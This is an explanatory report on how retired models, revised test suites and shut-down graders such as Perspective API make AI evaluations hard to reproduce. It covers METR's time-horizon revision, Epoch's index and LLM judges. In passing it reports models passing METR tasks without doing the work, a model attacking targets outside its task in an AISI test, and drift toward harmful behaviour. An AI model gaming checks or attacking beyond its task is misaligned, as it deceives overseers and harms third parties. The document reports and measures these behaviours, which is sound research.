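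In one test, Chen and colleagues asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its steps, using 638 characters on average, while the June version mostly answered just yes or no, using about four. On a second maths task, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two snapshots. Some variation is normal even within a single version. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), when Chen and colleagues put questions to the same version twice, 2.8% and 7.0% of answers changed.

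Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the paper. They distinguished between a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its long and expensive initial training, and its behaviour, which developers adjust often and cheaply afterwards. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt.

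They also noticed that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They ran the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly switched its default answer from "prime" in March to "composite" in June. They thought that all the models were equally bad at the task and that nothing in the paper showed a loss of ability.

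The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version, in which Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that called everything prime would score 50% on this mixture, so the March version must have recognised many of the composites, and the critics seem to have slightly overstated their case. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, which included many even numbers and multiples of five that the March version could reject by their last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version probably recognised the easy composites and guessed at the hard ones.

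The critics' main point, that a model answering in four characters has not followed the instruction to reason, still holds, and its score doesn't measure how well it would have done if it had. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a later talk that slightly different prompts were enough to bring out the capability. Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

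The distinction doesn't much help someone trying to reproduce a study with its original prompt, but the dispute shows why access matters. The critics found the flaw in the question set from the prompts and model responses that Chen and colleagues had released. To learn how the models handled composite numbers, they had to run both GPT-4 snapshots again, which was still possible in 2023. OpenAI has since retired both snapshots, so no one can now test whether a better prompt would have restored the June version's accuracy.

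Models have continued to change under a fixed name. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026, two months apart, through the same API name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In a count based on retirement dates, the model would appear available and unchanged throughout.

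### What authors and journals can do

Missing code and data caused the most failures in the software studies, and keeping old models would not fix that. Angermeir and colleagues want conferences and journals to require authors to publish both, except for sensitive material, and to list all the software an experiment needs. Existing incentives haven't worked very well. The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs many computing conferences, awards badges to papers whose materials reviewers have checked. Of 16 papers with its "reusable" badge, eight no longer met the requirements a year later.

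Exact version names help with a different problem, which is that later teams don't know which model to run. Eight of the 85 software papers didn't identify their model at all, and ten of the 18 promising ones didn't specify a fixed snapshot in their code. Wolfrath and colleagues compare exact version names to the drug lot numbers that clinical studies have to report. They want journals to require "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" rather than "GPT-4o", and suggest that publishers add a searchable field for the version and the date of use. Checklists for medical research have begun to ask for such details, but Wolfrath and colleagues report that researchers follow the checklists unevenly.

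Recording a model's version name is easy, and it would have removed one explanation for the gap in the code translation study. But it doesn't restore access to a retired model, and it helps only if the provider keeps the snapshot fixed, as OpenAI says it does. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that claim, but too few of the studies had recorded a snapshot.

Archived outputs let researchers correct scoring and analysis mistakes found after a model is retired, and rescore the same answers if a grading tool changes. Sarkar recommends treating the raw output of every run as the main product of an evaluation and dating each measurement. Teams need to save outputs from the first run. Sarkar began partway through his own study, so he had to leave one of the eight ranked models out of part of the analysis. In medicine, patient confidentiality will sometimes prevent a team from publishing outputs,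 but the team could still keep them privately for an auditor.

For questions that need new outputs, the proposed remedy is to run the experiment on an open-weight model as well. Half of the 85 software papers had no such comparison. If an effect appears in both models, later researchers can keep testing it in the open one with new prompts or corrected questions. They still can't confirm the closed model's exact score. Angermeir and colleagues didn't examine whether papers with an open comparison are easier to replicate. Researchers also need to keep their own copy of the weights, since a hosted copy can disappear within weeks, as Sarkar's did. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper, and preferring open models to closed ones for work that has to stay reproducible for years, such as clinical guidelines and submissions to regulators.

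## METR's revised task suite and the 19 models it did not retest

A trend line is harder to preserve than a single study. A team that publishes one study can record the model snapshot, archive the outputs and leave the study as it is. An evaluator maintaining a trend line keeps adding models and eventually has to change the test, and then the old models need retesting. In January 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, revised the test behind one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It had estimates for 33 models from the old version and re-estimated only 14 of them.

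### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. The time horizon describes how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

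METR uses a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. If nobody has attempted a task or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates its length. METR (2026) explains that it leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting them would make the tasks look longer, and such conventions could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

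METR next tries scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six to eight times on each task in the suite and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model passed without doing the work. According to METR, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks and requires access to the model throughout.

METR then fits a curve to the model's success rates:

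success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 should succeed in 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. METR fits each model separately, choosing the h and β that best match the recorded results and giving less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks.

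METR estimates the trend by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

### A larger suite and new software

The January revision increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 because the best models were succeeding at most of the old ones. It also corrected tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR could make some of these changes using stored results, but most required new runs.

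| Change | Tasks | Can METR apply it to an old model's stored runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the suite | 73 | No |
| Definition changed | 40 | Only if the fault was in the scoring |
| Only the human time changed | 13 | Yes |
| Removed from the suite | 15 | Yes, by leaving the results out |

The added and redefined tasks make up 113 of the 228 in the revised suite, just under half. Without new runs, METR would have had to judge an old model on only the other 115.

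The larger suite made estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The interval is still wide, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To check whether the move affected scores, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different task scores, both higher in Vivaria. On the new tasks, METR compared three models and found nearly the same horizons in both programs. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes. That conclusion rests on the models it could test.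 Some of them were evidently sensitive to the switch, and METR can't find out whether a withdrawn model would have been too.

### Why METR retested only 14 models

METR gives three reasons for leaving models out. Some were no longer publicly available. Some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others were far behind the best models when they came out, so they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR doesn't say how many models each reason covers, and it presents the reasons as examples, so there may be more.

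Retirement does not explain all 19 omissions. METR's comparison table has no new estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic kept the first in service until August 2026 and the second until November. Neither was far behind GPT-5 on the old suite. METR may have lacked the time. By March it had new-suite results for Opus 4.1 and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another of the 19, leaving 17 models without them. Access isn't always enough for a retest, either. Anyone can still run GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019, but it is too old for a test designed for models that use tools.

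METR ran two of the older models on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. These were o1-preview and GPT-4-32k-0314, a version of the first GPT-4 snapshot that accepts longer prompts. METR used Vivaria because the new software wasn't ready, so the results are not quite equivalent to the others, but they gave the new trend a starting point in March 2023. This only works if the new tasks are ready before the old model is withdrawn, and two months' notice may not be enough time to write and check them.

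### What retesting changed

METR's revised suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which changes the slope of the trend. If it had changed every model's horizon by the same proportion, the slope would have stayed the same and the revision would have done little harm to the trend.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
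| GPT-4, November 2023 snapshot (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend, but it considers the new suite better overall.

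The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns against concluding that the difference is noise. The interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. METR also fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models, so some of the change could come from the missing models. Anyone can test this by refitting the old trend with only the models that METR retested, since METR has published the data for both versions.

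### Joining old and new estimates

METR had no new results for any model from before 2023, so it could not calculate a trend back to 2019 from new results alone. Instead, it combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with its new estimates for later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original.

The match is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the three earliest points are identical in both lines and points at the end of a line strongly affect its slope. The joined line also fits the data slightly less well. Progress may have sped up after 2023, or part of the bend may come from the join, where a model measured on the old suite sits next to GPT-4 measured on the new one. Retesting GPT-3.5 would help separate the two explanations. It might well have scored lower, as GPT-4 did. But all the added tasks came from HCAST, the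 harder part of the suite, and a very weak model that fails nearly all of them adds little information to the curve. METR marks the three points in both colours on its chart, so readers can see where the join is.

A calculation with two models shows how much a join can matter. OpenAI released GPT-4 0314 in March 2023 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 986 days later. Dividing 986 by the number of doublings between their horizons gives a doubling time:

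doubling time = 986 / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

| Estimates used | GPT-4 0314, minutes | Claude Opus 4.5, minutes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the old suite | 5.4 | 289 | 172 days |
| Both from the new suite | 3.5 | 320 | 151 days |
| GPT-4 from the old suite, Opus from the new | 5.4 | 320 | 167 days |

This arithmetic is illustrative and uses January's figures; METR calculates its own doubling times by fitting a line to many models. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 before METR could run the new tasks, the table would have only its first and third rows, and the revision would seem to have shortened the doubling time by five days. The actual difference is 21 days, mostly because of GPT-4's lower score. After another three years, the horizon would be about 1.6 times as long with a doubling time of 151 days as with one of 167 days.

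The uncertainty in each horizon is larger than this. On the new suite, the interval is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 0314 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. But some of that uncertainty affects both models in the same direction. A suite with unusually easy tasks will probably raise both estimates, and that error partly cancels when the two are compared. Errors are less likely to cancel when the models were tested on different suites.

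Readers can also easily combine figures from the two versions by accident. In September 2026, an answer in the Q&A on METR's tracker still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, close to the 138 minutes measured on the old suite. In January, METR had estimated it at more than three and a half hours on the new suite. A reader who took GPT-5's figure from that answer and Opus 4.6's from the chart on the same page would overestimate the progress between the two models.

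### The March correction and the limits of stored results

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a different kind of mistake. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves when fitting the results, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks, and removing the penalty reduced their horizons by up to 20%. Weak models' horizons had tended to be slightly too low, but the effect on them was smaller. The correction therefore flattens the trend a little, and the doubling times from January are probably somewhat too short.

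METR could make this correction for every model, whether or not anyone could still run it. METR applied the penalty only when fitting a curve to the success rates, so the recorded passes and failures were still valid. METR's account mentions no new runs and shows corrected curves for 20 models, including o1-preview, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired the previous October.

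METR used the same records to see how much its other choices mattered. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered its March estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is very good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them contain. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the estimated lengths of tasks lowered Opus 4.6's by roughly 25–40%, though METR is very unsure about that adjustment.

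Outsiders can do this work too, since METR publishes its code and data. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) fits new curves to 36 models, more than METR had tested on either suite by January, and comes with a program that repeats the whole analysis. Gulyas did not need access to any of the models.

Reanalysis can therefore correct formulas and human times and remove bad tasks, but it cannot provide results from attempts the model never made. METR could have dropped the 15 faulty tasks from GPT-4's old results and updated the human times, but it would not have known how GPT-4 would do on the 73 new tasks. Likewise, if an evaluator finds a scaffold in 2027 that doubles what current models can do, nobody will be able to say how much it would have helped o1-preview.

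In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. It extended the tests again in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. By the time the update appeared, Anthropic had retired Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and the first GPT-4 snapshot had been unavailable since March.

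Losing the oldest models matters less for very long tasks. A model with a four-minute horizon will fail almost every task that takes a person a week, and an evaluator can reasonably assume that result without running the model. The loss matters more for the open-ended tasks. In one of them, Newsroom America reports, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. GPT-4 could have attempted this task, and its score would have shown whether judgement has improved as quickly as coding since 2023. Without that score, a trend in judgement can start only with models that were still running when METR had the test ready.

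### Estimating a retired model's position from shared tests

An evaluator who can't rerun a model can try to estimate its score from other models that took both tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 122 minutes on METR's old suite. Scores for the five 2025 models in the comparison above rose by 7% to 55% on the new suite, so Sonnet 4.5 would probably have scored roughly 130 to 190 minutes on it. The method gives little guidance for GPT-3.5, because every model METR retested was stronger.

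Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this on a much larger scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one. Results from a third model that took both show how much harder the hard test is, which makes it possible to score the other two on the same scale.

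Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI estimates difficulty and capability together from the scores. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 25% and a model with a capability of 150 about 72%.

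Retired models can stay in the index because it needs only recorded scores. OpenAI had scheduled o1 for shutdown in October 2026. Epoch AI gives the model a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. That score can still change after retirement, because new results for other models alter the estimated difficulty of the tests o1 took. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, o1's interval covers roughly half a doubling.

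Epoch AI defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Their existing scores will keep the scale in place, but nobody will be able to run them on new benchmarks through the developers' services. Epoch AI will have to connect new tests to them through models that are still available, and later through models that overlapped with those, and each extra link can add error.

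### Where linking fails

The method needs enough overlap between the benchmarks on which different models have been tested. Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near zero or 100% give little information about a model's ability. If a closed model has only three such scores when its developer withdraws it, nobody outside the company can add a fourth. Ho and colleagues also think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first.

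It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find it a useful simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explained 81% of the variation in results on average. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, but some correlation is expected because every benchmark contributes to the index and newer models tend to do better at everything.

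The assumption matters when someone estimates a missing result on a particular test. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability scores into METR time horizons. Applying the formula to their listed scores gives estimates to compare with METR's measurements.

| Model | Estimate from other benchmarks, minutes | METR's old suite, minutes | METR's new suite, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
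| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

For the three OpenAI models, the estimates are fairly close to METR's measurements. The GPT-4 estimate is closer to the new result than to the old one, even though Ho and colleagues published the formula before METR released the new suite. The estimates for the two Claude models are much too low, Opus 4's by more than half. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that Claude models tend to be better at coding than their overall scores suggest, since METR's tasks are mostly about software. The comparison somewhat favors the method because Ho and colleagues used some of METR's old results to fit the formula. Even so, the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to have shown that GPT-4's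 horizon would fall by 35% on the new suite.

Differences in how people run the tests can also distort the links. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues used came from outside sources, which often tested different models with different scaffolds. A model may look weak because its scaffold was poor, and once the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody can retest it with a better scaffold.

The general index contains almost no benchmarks for some subjects, such as cybersecurity, so Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to produce a separate cyber score. An old model without results on such tests can have a precise general score that gives little information about its ability to attack a network. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also warns against using the separate scores for mathematics or coding to compare long-term progress across subjects, because the method makes them all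 rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The more serious gap for safety research is that the index covers only what models can do. Whether a model attacks targets outside its task depends on how its developer trained it to behave and on the details of the test. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been unavailable by the time of AISI's September test, AISI could not have estimated the model's 6.3% rate of such attacks from benchmark scores.

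## Perspective API and other graders that change or close

Epoch AI can keep o1 in its index because the index needs only recorded scores. But a grader produced those scores, and on many safety tests the grader is a hosted service that its owner can change or shut down. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates how toxic text is. Jigsaw has offered it since 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026.

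### How a moderation tool became a safety grader

Jigsaw built Perspective to help websites moderate comments. A program sends it a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The number reflects the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.7. Researchers usually convert the score to a yes or no by choosing a threshold, often 0.5.

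Perspective API was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, and 18 were critiques.

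Many of the evaluations follow RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark that tests how readily a model produces toxic text. It contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, each split into a prompt and a continuation. An evaluator has the model write 25 continuations of each prompt and scores them all with Perspective. One common measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged across prompts. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford, included a smaller version with 1,000 prompts and five continuations each.

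Perspective therefore helped select the sentences, sorted the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and graded the answers. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with published results had to use it too. Some developers, including Google and DeepMind, also used it to remove toxic text from training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data can inherit Perspective's mistakes and still score well, because Perspective also grades its answers.

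### The same text scored in 2020 and 2023

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to fix its weaknesses. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all, and users had no way to request an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text with the newer version, starting with RealToxicityPrompts.

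| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts rated toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | About 25,000 | 48,600 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the counts in their table give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

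Many of the new scores were clearly better. Scores fell from 0.87 to 0.01 for a line about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and from 0.84 to 0.11 for one explaining that arthropods are invertebrates. They rose from below 0.25 to above 0.6 for several prompts with inventive compound swear words. Jigsaw had good reason to make these changes, but they put scores from 2020 and 2023 on different scales.

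The team then rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM, which was only about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs, where first is least toxic. Scores for the most recently added models didn't change, because HELM had already scored them with the newer version of Perspective. Older models had therefore looked worse than newer ones partly because of when they were tested.

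The changes in rank make the problem look bigger than it was. Text-curie-001 rose 12 places when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models hardly moved. Most of those models came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, but they published their code and data, so anyone can check the result.

The effect was larger for UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic. Rescoring the same outputs a few months after publication lowered their expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had taken its comparison figures from a 2021 paper, which used an older version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods with the same version, UDDIA compared less favourably with the others than it had in the published results.

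### Separating a change of grader from a change of model

Suppose the old grader flags 20 of a model's 100 outputs, and the new grader flags 12 of the same 100. The whole difference comes from the change of grader. Now suppose a newer model answers the same prompts and the new grader flags 15 of its outputs.

| | Flagged by the old grader | Flagged by the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's 100 stored outputs | 20 | 12 |
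| New model's 100 outputs | Not scored | 15 |

Someone who compares the published 20 with the new 15 will conclude that the newer model is less toxic. Rescoring the stored outputs splits that difference into two parts:

15 − 20 = (12 − 20) + (15 − 12) = −8 + 3

Changing the grader lowered the count by eight, and changing the model raised it by three. With only 100 outputs from each model, a gap of three could easily be due to chance, so the evaluator should report no clear difference between the models. An evaluator who had kept the figure of 20 but not the outputs could not have found this out.

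Rescoring each model's own outputs with the new grader is much better than applying a conversion factor to the old results. If the new grader flags 12 where the old one flagged 20, multiplying every old result by 0.6 would be safe only if the graders differed in the same way on every model's text. The revision of Perspective lowered scores for foreign names and technical terms and raised them for unusual swear words, so a model that wrote about Indonesian football would need a very different factor from one that swore a lot.

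Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever it adds a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model, and flag or remove any that they can't rescore. The control set can also reveal unannounced updates to the grader. This works as long as the grader is still running.

### Can another classifier continue the series?

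According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool, and a shift in its own mission to new challenges. It offers no direct help with migration. It mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective but names none of them, and it has not committed to supplying an equivalent replacement.

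Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and for higher usage limits in February 2026. A team that already has access can still rescore its stored outputs this month, up to its existing limit.

Hartmann and colleagues considered the main alternatives and concluded that none of them both has a fixed version and states clearly what it measures.

| Classifier | Can users fix the version? | Difficulty in continuing Perspective's series |
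|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, it is open | Covers seven languages and rates swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | No, the model behind its alias may change | Uses OpenAI's own 13 categories |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes, they have open weights | The user's prompt defines what counts as harmful |

Detoxify is probably the closest match. Its makers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it largely reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues count this as a flaw, and it may well be one in a new measure, but it helps when extending an old series. Using OpenAI's service would repeat the original problem, because OpenAI could retire it, as it did with its previous moderation classifier, text-moderation, in October 2025.

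Another classifier cannot directly continue Perspective's series of scores, but it can start a new one, and evaluators can link the two series if both tools have scored the same texts. Hartmann and colleagues have made this easier by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Anyone can run Detoxify on the same snippets and see where its scores differ from Perspective's.

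The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, partly because of licences and privacy. Users have to fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. The archive also can't show how Perspective would have scored a future model's output. An evaluator who wants to link results for particular models should score those models' stored outputs with Perspective before it closes, then again with the new classifier.

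Hartmann and colleagues doubt that the series should continue. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It also agreed poorly with human coders about which tweets from members of the US Congress were uncivil, scoring at most 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Hartmann and colleagues want new evaluations to use human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores, and to use the archive only for historical comparison. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

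I would be a mistake to go on using a poor grader only because it is familiar.

Claims that language models have become less toxic since 2020 still rest partly on Perspective's scores. The most direct way to check these claims would be to run Perspective's old versions. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release those versions, along with the instructions it gave the people who labelled the training data. They also suggest handing the project to another organisation. Meta did this in 2022, when it transferred its evaluation platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons.

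### Language models as graders

Evaluators increasingly use a general language model as the grader, so a benchmark can be graded the same way only until that model is retired. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. For its leaderboard of results on the exam, Scale Labs uses OpenAI's o3-mini-2025-01-31 to extract each model's final answer and compare it with the correct one.

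OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would shut down this snapshot on 23 October. In July, Scale Labs still named it as the judge, and there seems to be no public announcement of a successor. The maintainers did record the exact snapshot, so later readers know which scores came from it.

The damage is probably small in this case because each question has a short, fixed answer, so a new judge should nearly always give the same grade. Scale AI does note that small differences could arise. The maintainers could measure them by regrading the stored answers of models already on the leaderboard with the new judge.

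A change of judge matters more when grading requires interpretation. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) introduces PerspectiveBench, which tests whether a model keeps to the viewpoint a user asked about and is unrelated to Jigsaw's tool. The benchmark's judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Google planned to reroute from 1 December, so anyone who runs the test now may get grades from Gemini 3.8 Flash instead.

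Some of the benchmark's findings would probably hold under a new judge. On the simplest questions, GPT-5's faithfulness score rose from 33 to 68 when the model received the right documents, a gap that a change of judge is unlikely to erase. But with those documents, GPT-5 scored 61.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 62.7 for keeping to the viewpoint, and a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could easily reverse their order.

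Teams that train their own graders on a developer's platform can also lose them. When OpenAI closed its first fine-tuning service on 4 January 2024, customers lost the models they had trained with it, and OpenAI told them to train new ones. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs, and graders they have already trained will work only until OpenAI retires the base model.

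### Claude's sampling settings

A grader can also become less consistent when its developer removes a setting. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 so that a model gives nearly the same verdict each time it grades the same answer. At that temperature, the model almost always chooses the most probable next piece of text. The top_k setting limits the choice to the k most probable pieces, and top_p limits it to the most probable pieces whose probabilities add up to p.

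Anthropic removed all three from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes any of them now returns an error. Anthropic says removed settings no longer apply to current models, and recommends guiding the model's behaviour through the prompt. Users can request consistent verdicts in a prompt, but they can't use it to control how the software draws the next piece of text.

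Older API versions still accept the settings for older models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models they accept only the default values. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, new releases of its programming libraries use the October version by default, so a routine update can break an old evaluation script. The error is at least easier to notice than a setting the API silently ignores.

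Evaluators who use a newer Claude model as a grader can have it mark each answer several times and take the majority verdict, though this costs more. They should also have it grade a common set of answers twice. If the same grader flags 12 answers the first time and 14 the second, a difference of two flags between models is very little evidence that the models differ.

The change affects the tested models too. Scale Labs runs Humanity's Last Exam at temperature 0 "when configurable", so its leaderboard can mix models tested at 0 with models tested at their defaults. An evaluator with old results for Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 could rerun it at the default temperature and compare later models with the new results. Anthropic has promised to keep Opus 4.6 in service only until 5 February 2027.

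### OpenAI's Evals dashboard

OpenAI's Evals platform let developers upload test questions, choose a model and graders, and store the results on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close the platform. Existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October, and in late November OpenAI still gave 30 November as the shutdown date for both the dashboard and the API. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) gives the same date.

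How much a team loses when a grader closes depends on how hard the grader is to rebuild. In OpenAI's example, a model sorts IT support tickets into hardware, software and other, and the grader checks whether the model's answer exactly matches a human label. A programmer can rebuild that grader in a few lines of code. A grader that uses a language model is harder to reproduce because its results depend on the model snapshot, the instructions and the settings. A team that saved only the final percentages can't check whether its rebuilt grader grades answers the same way as the old one.

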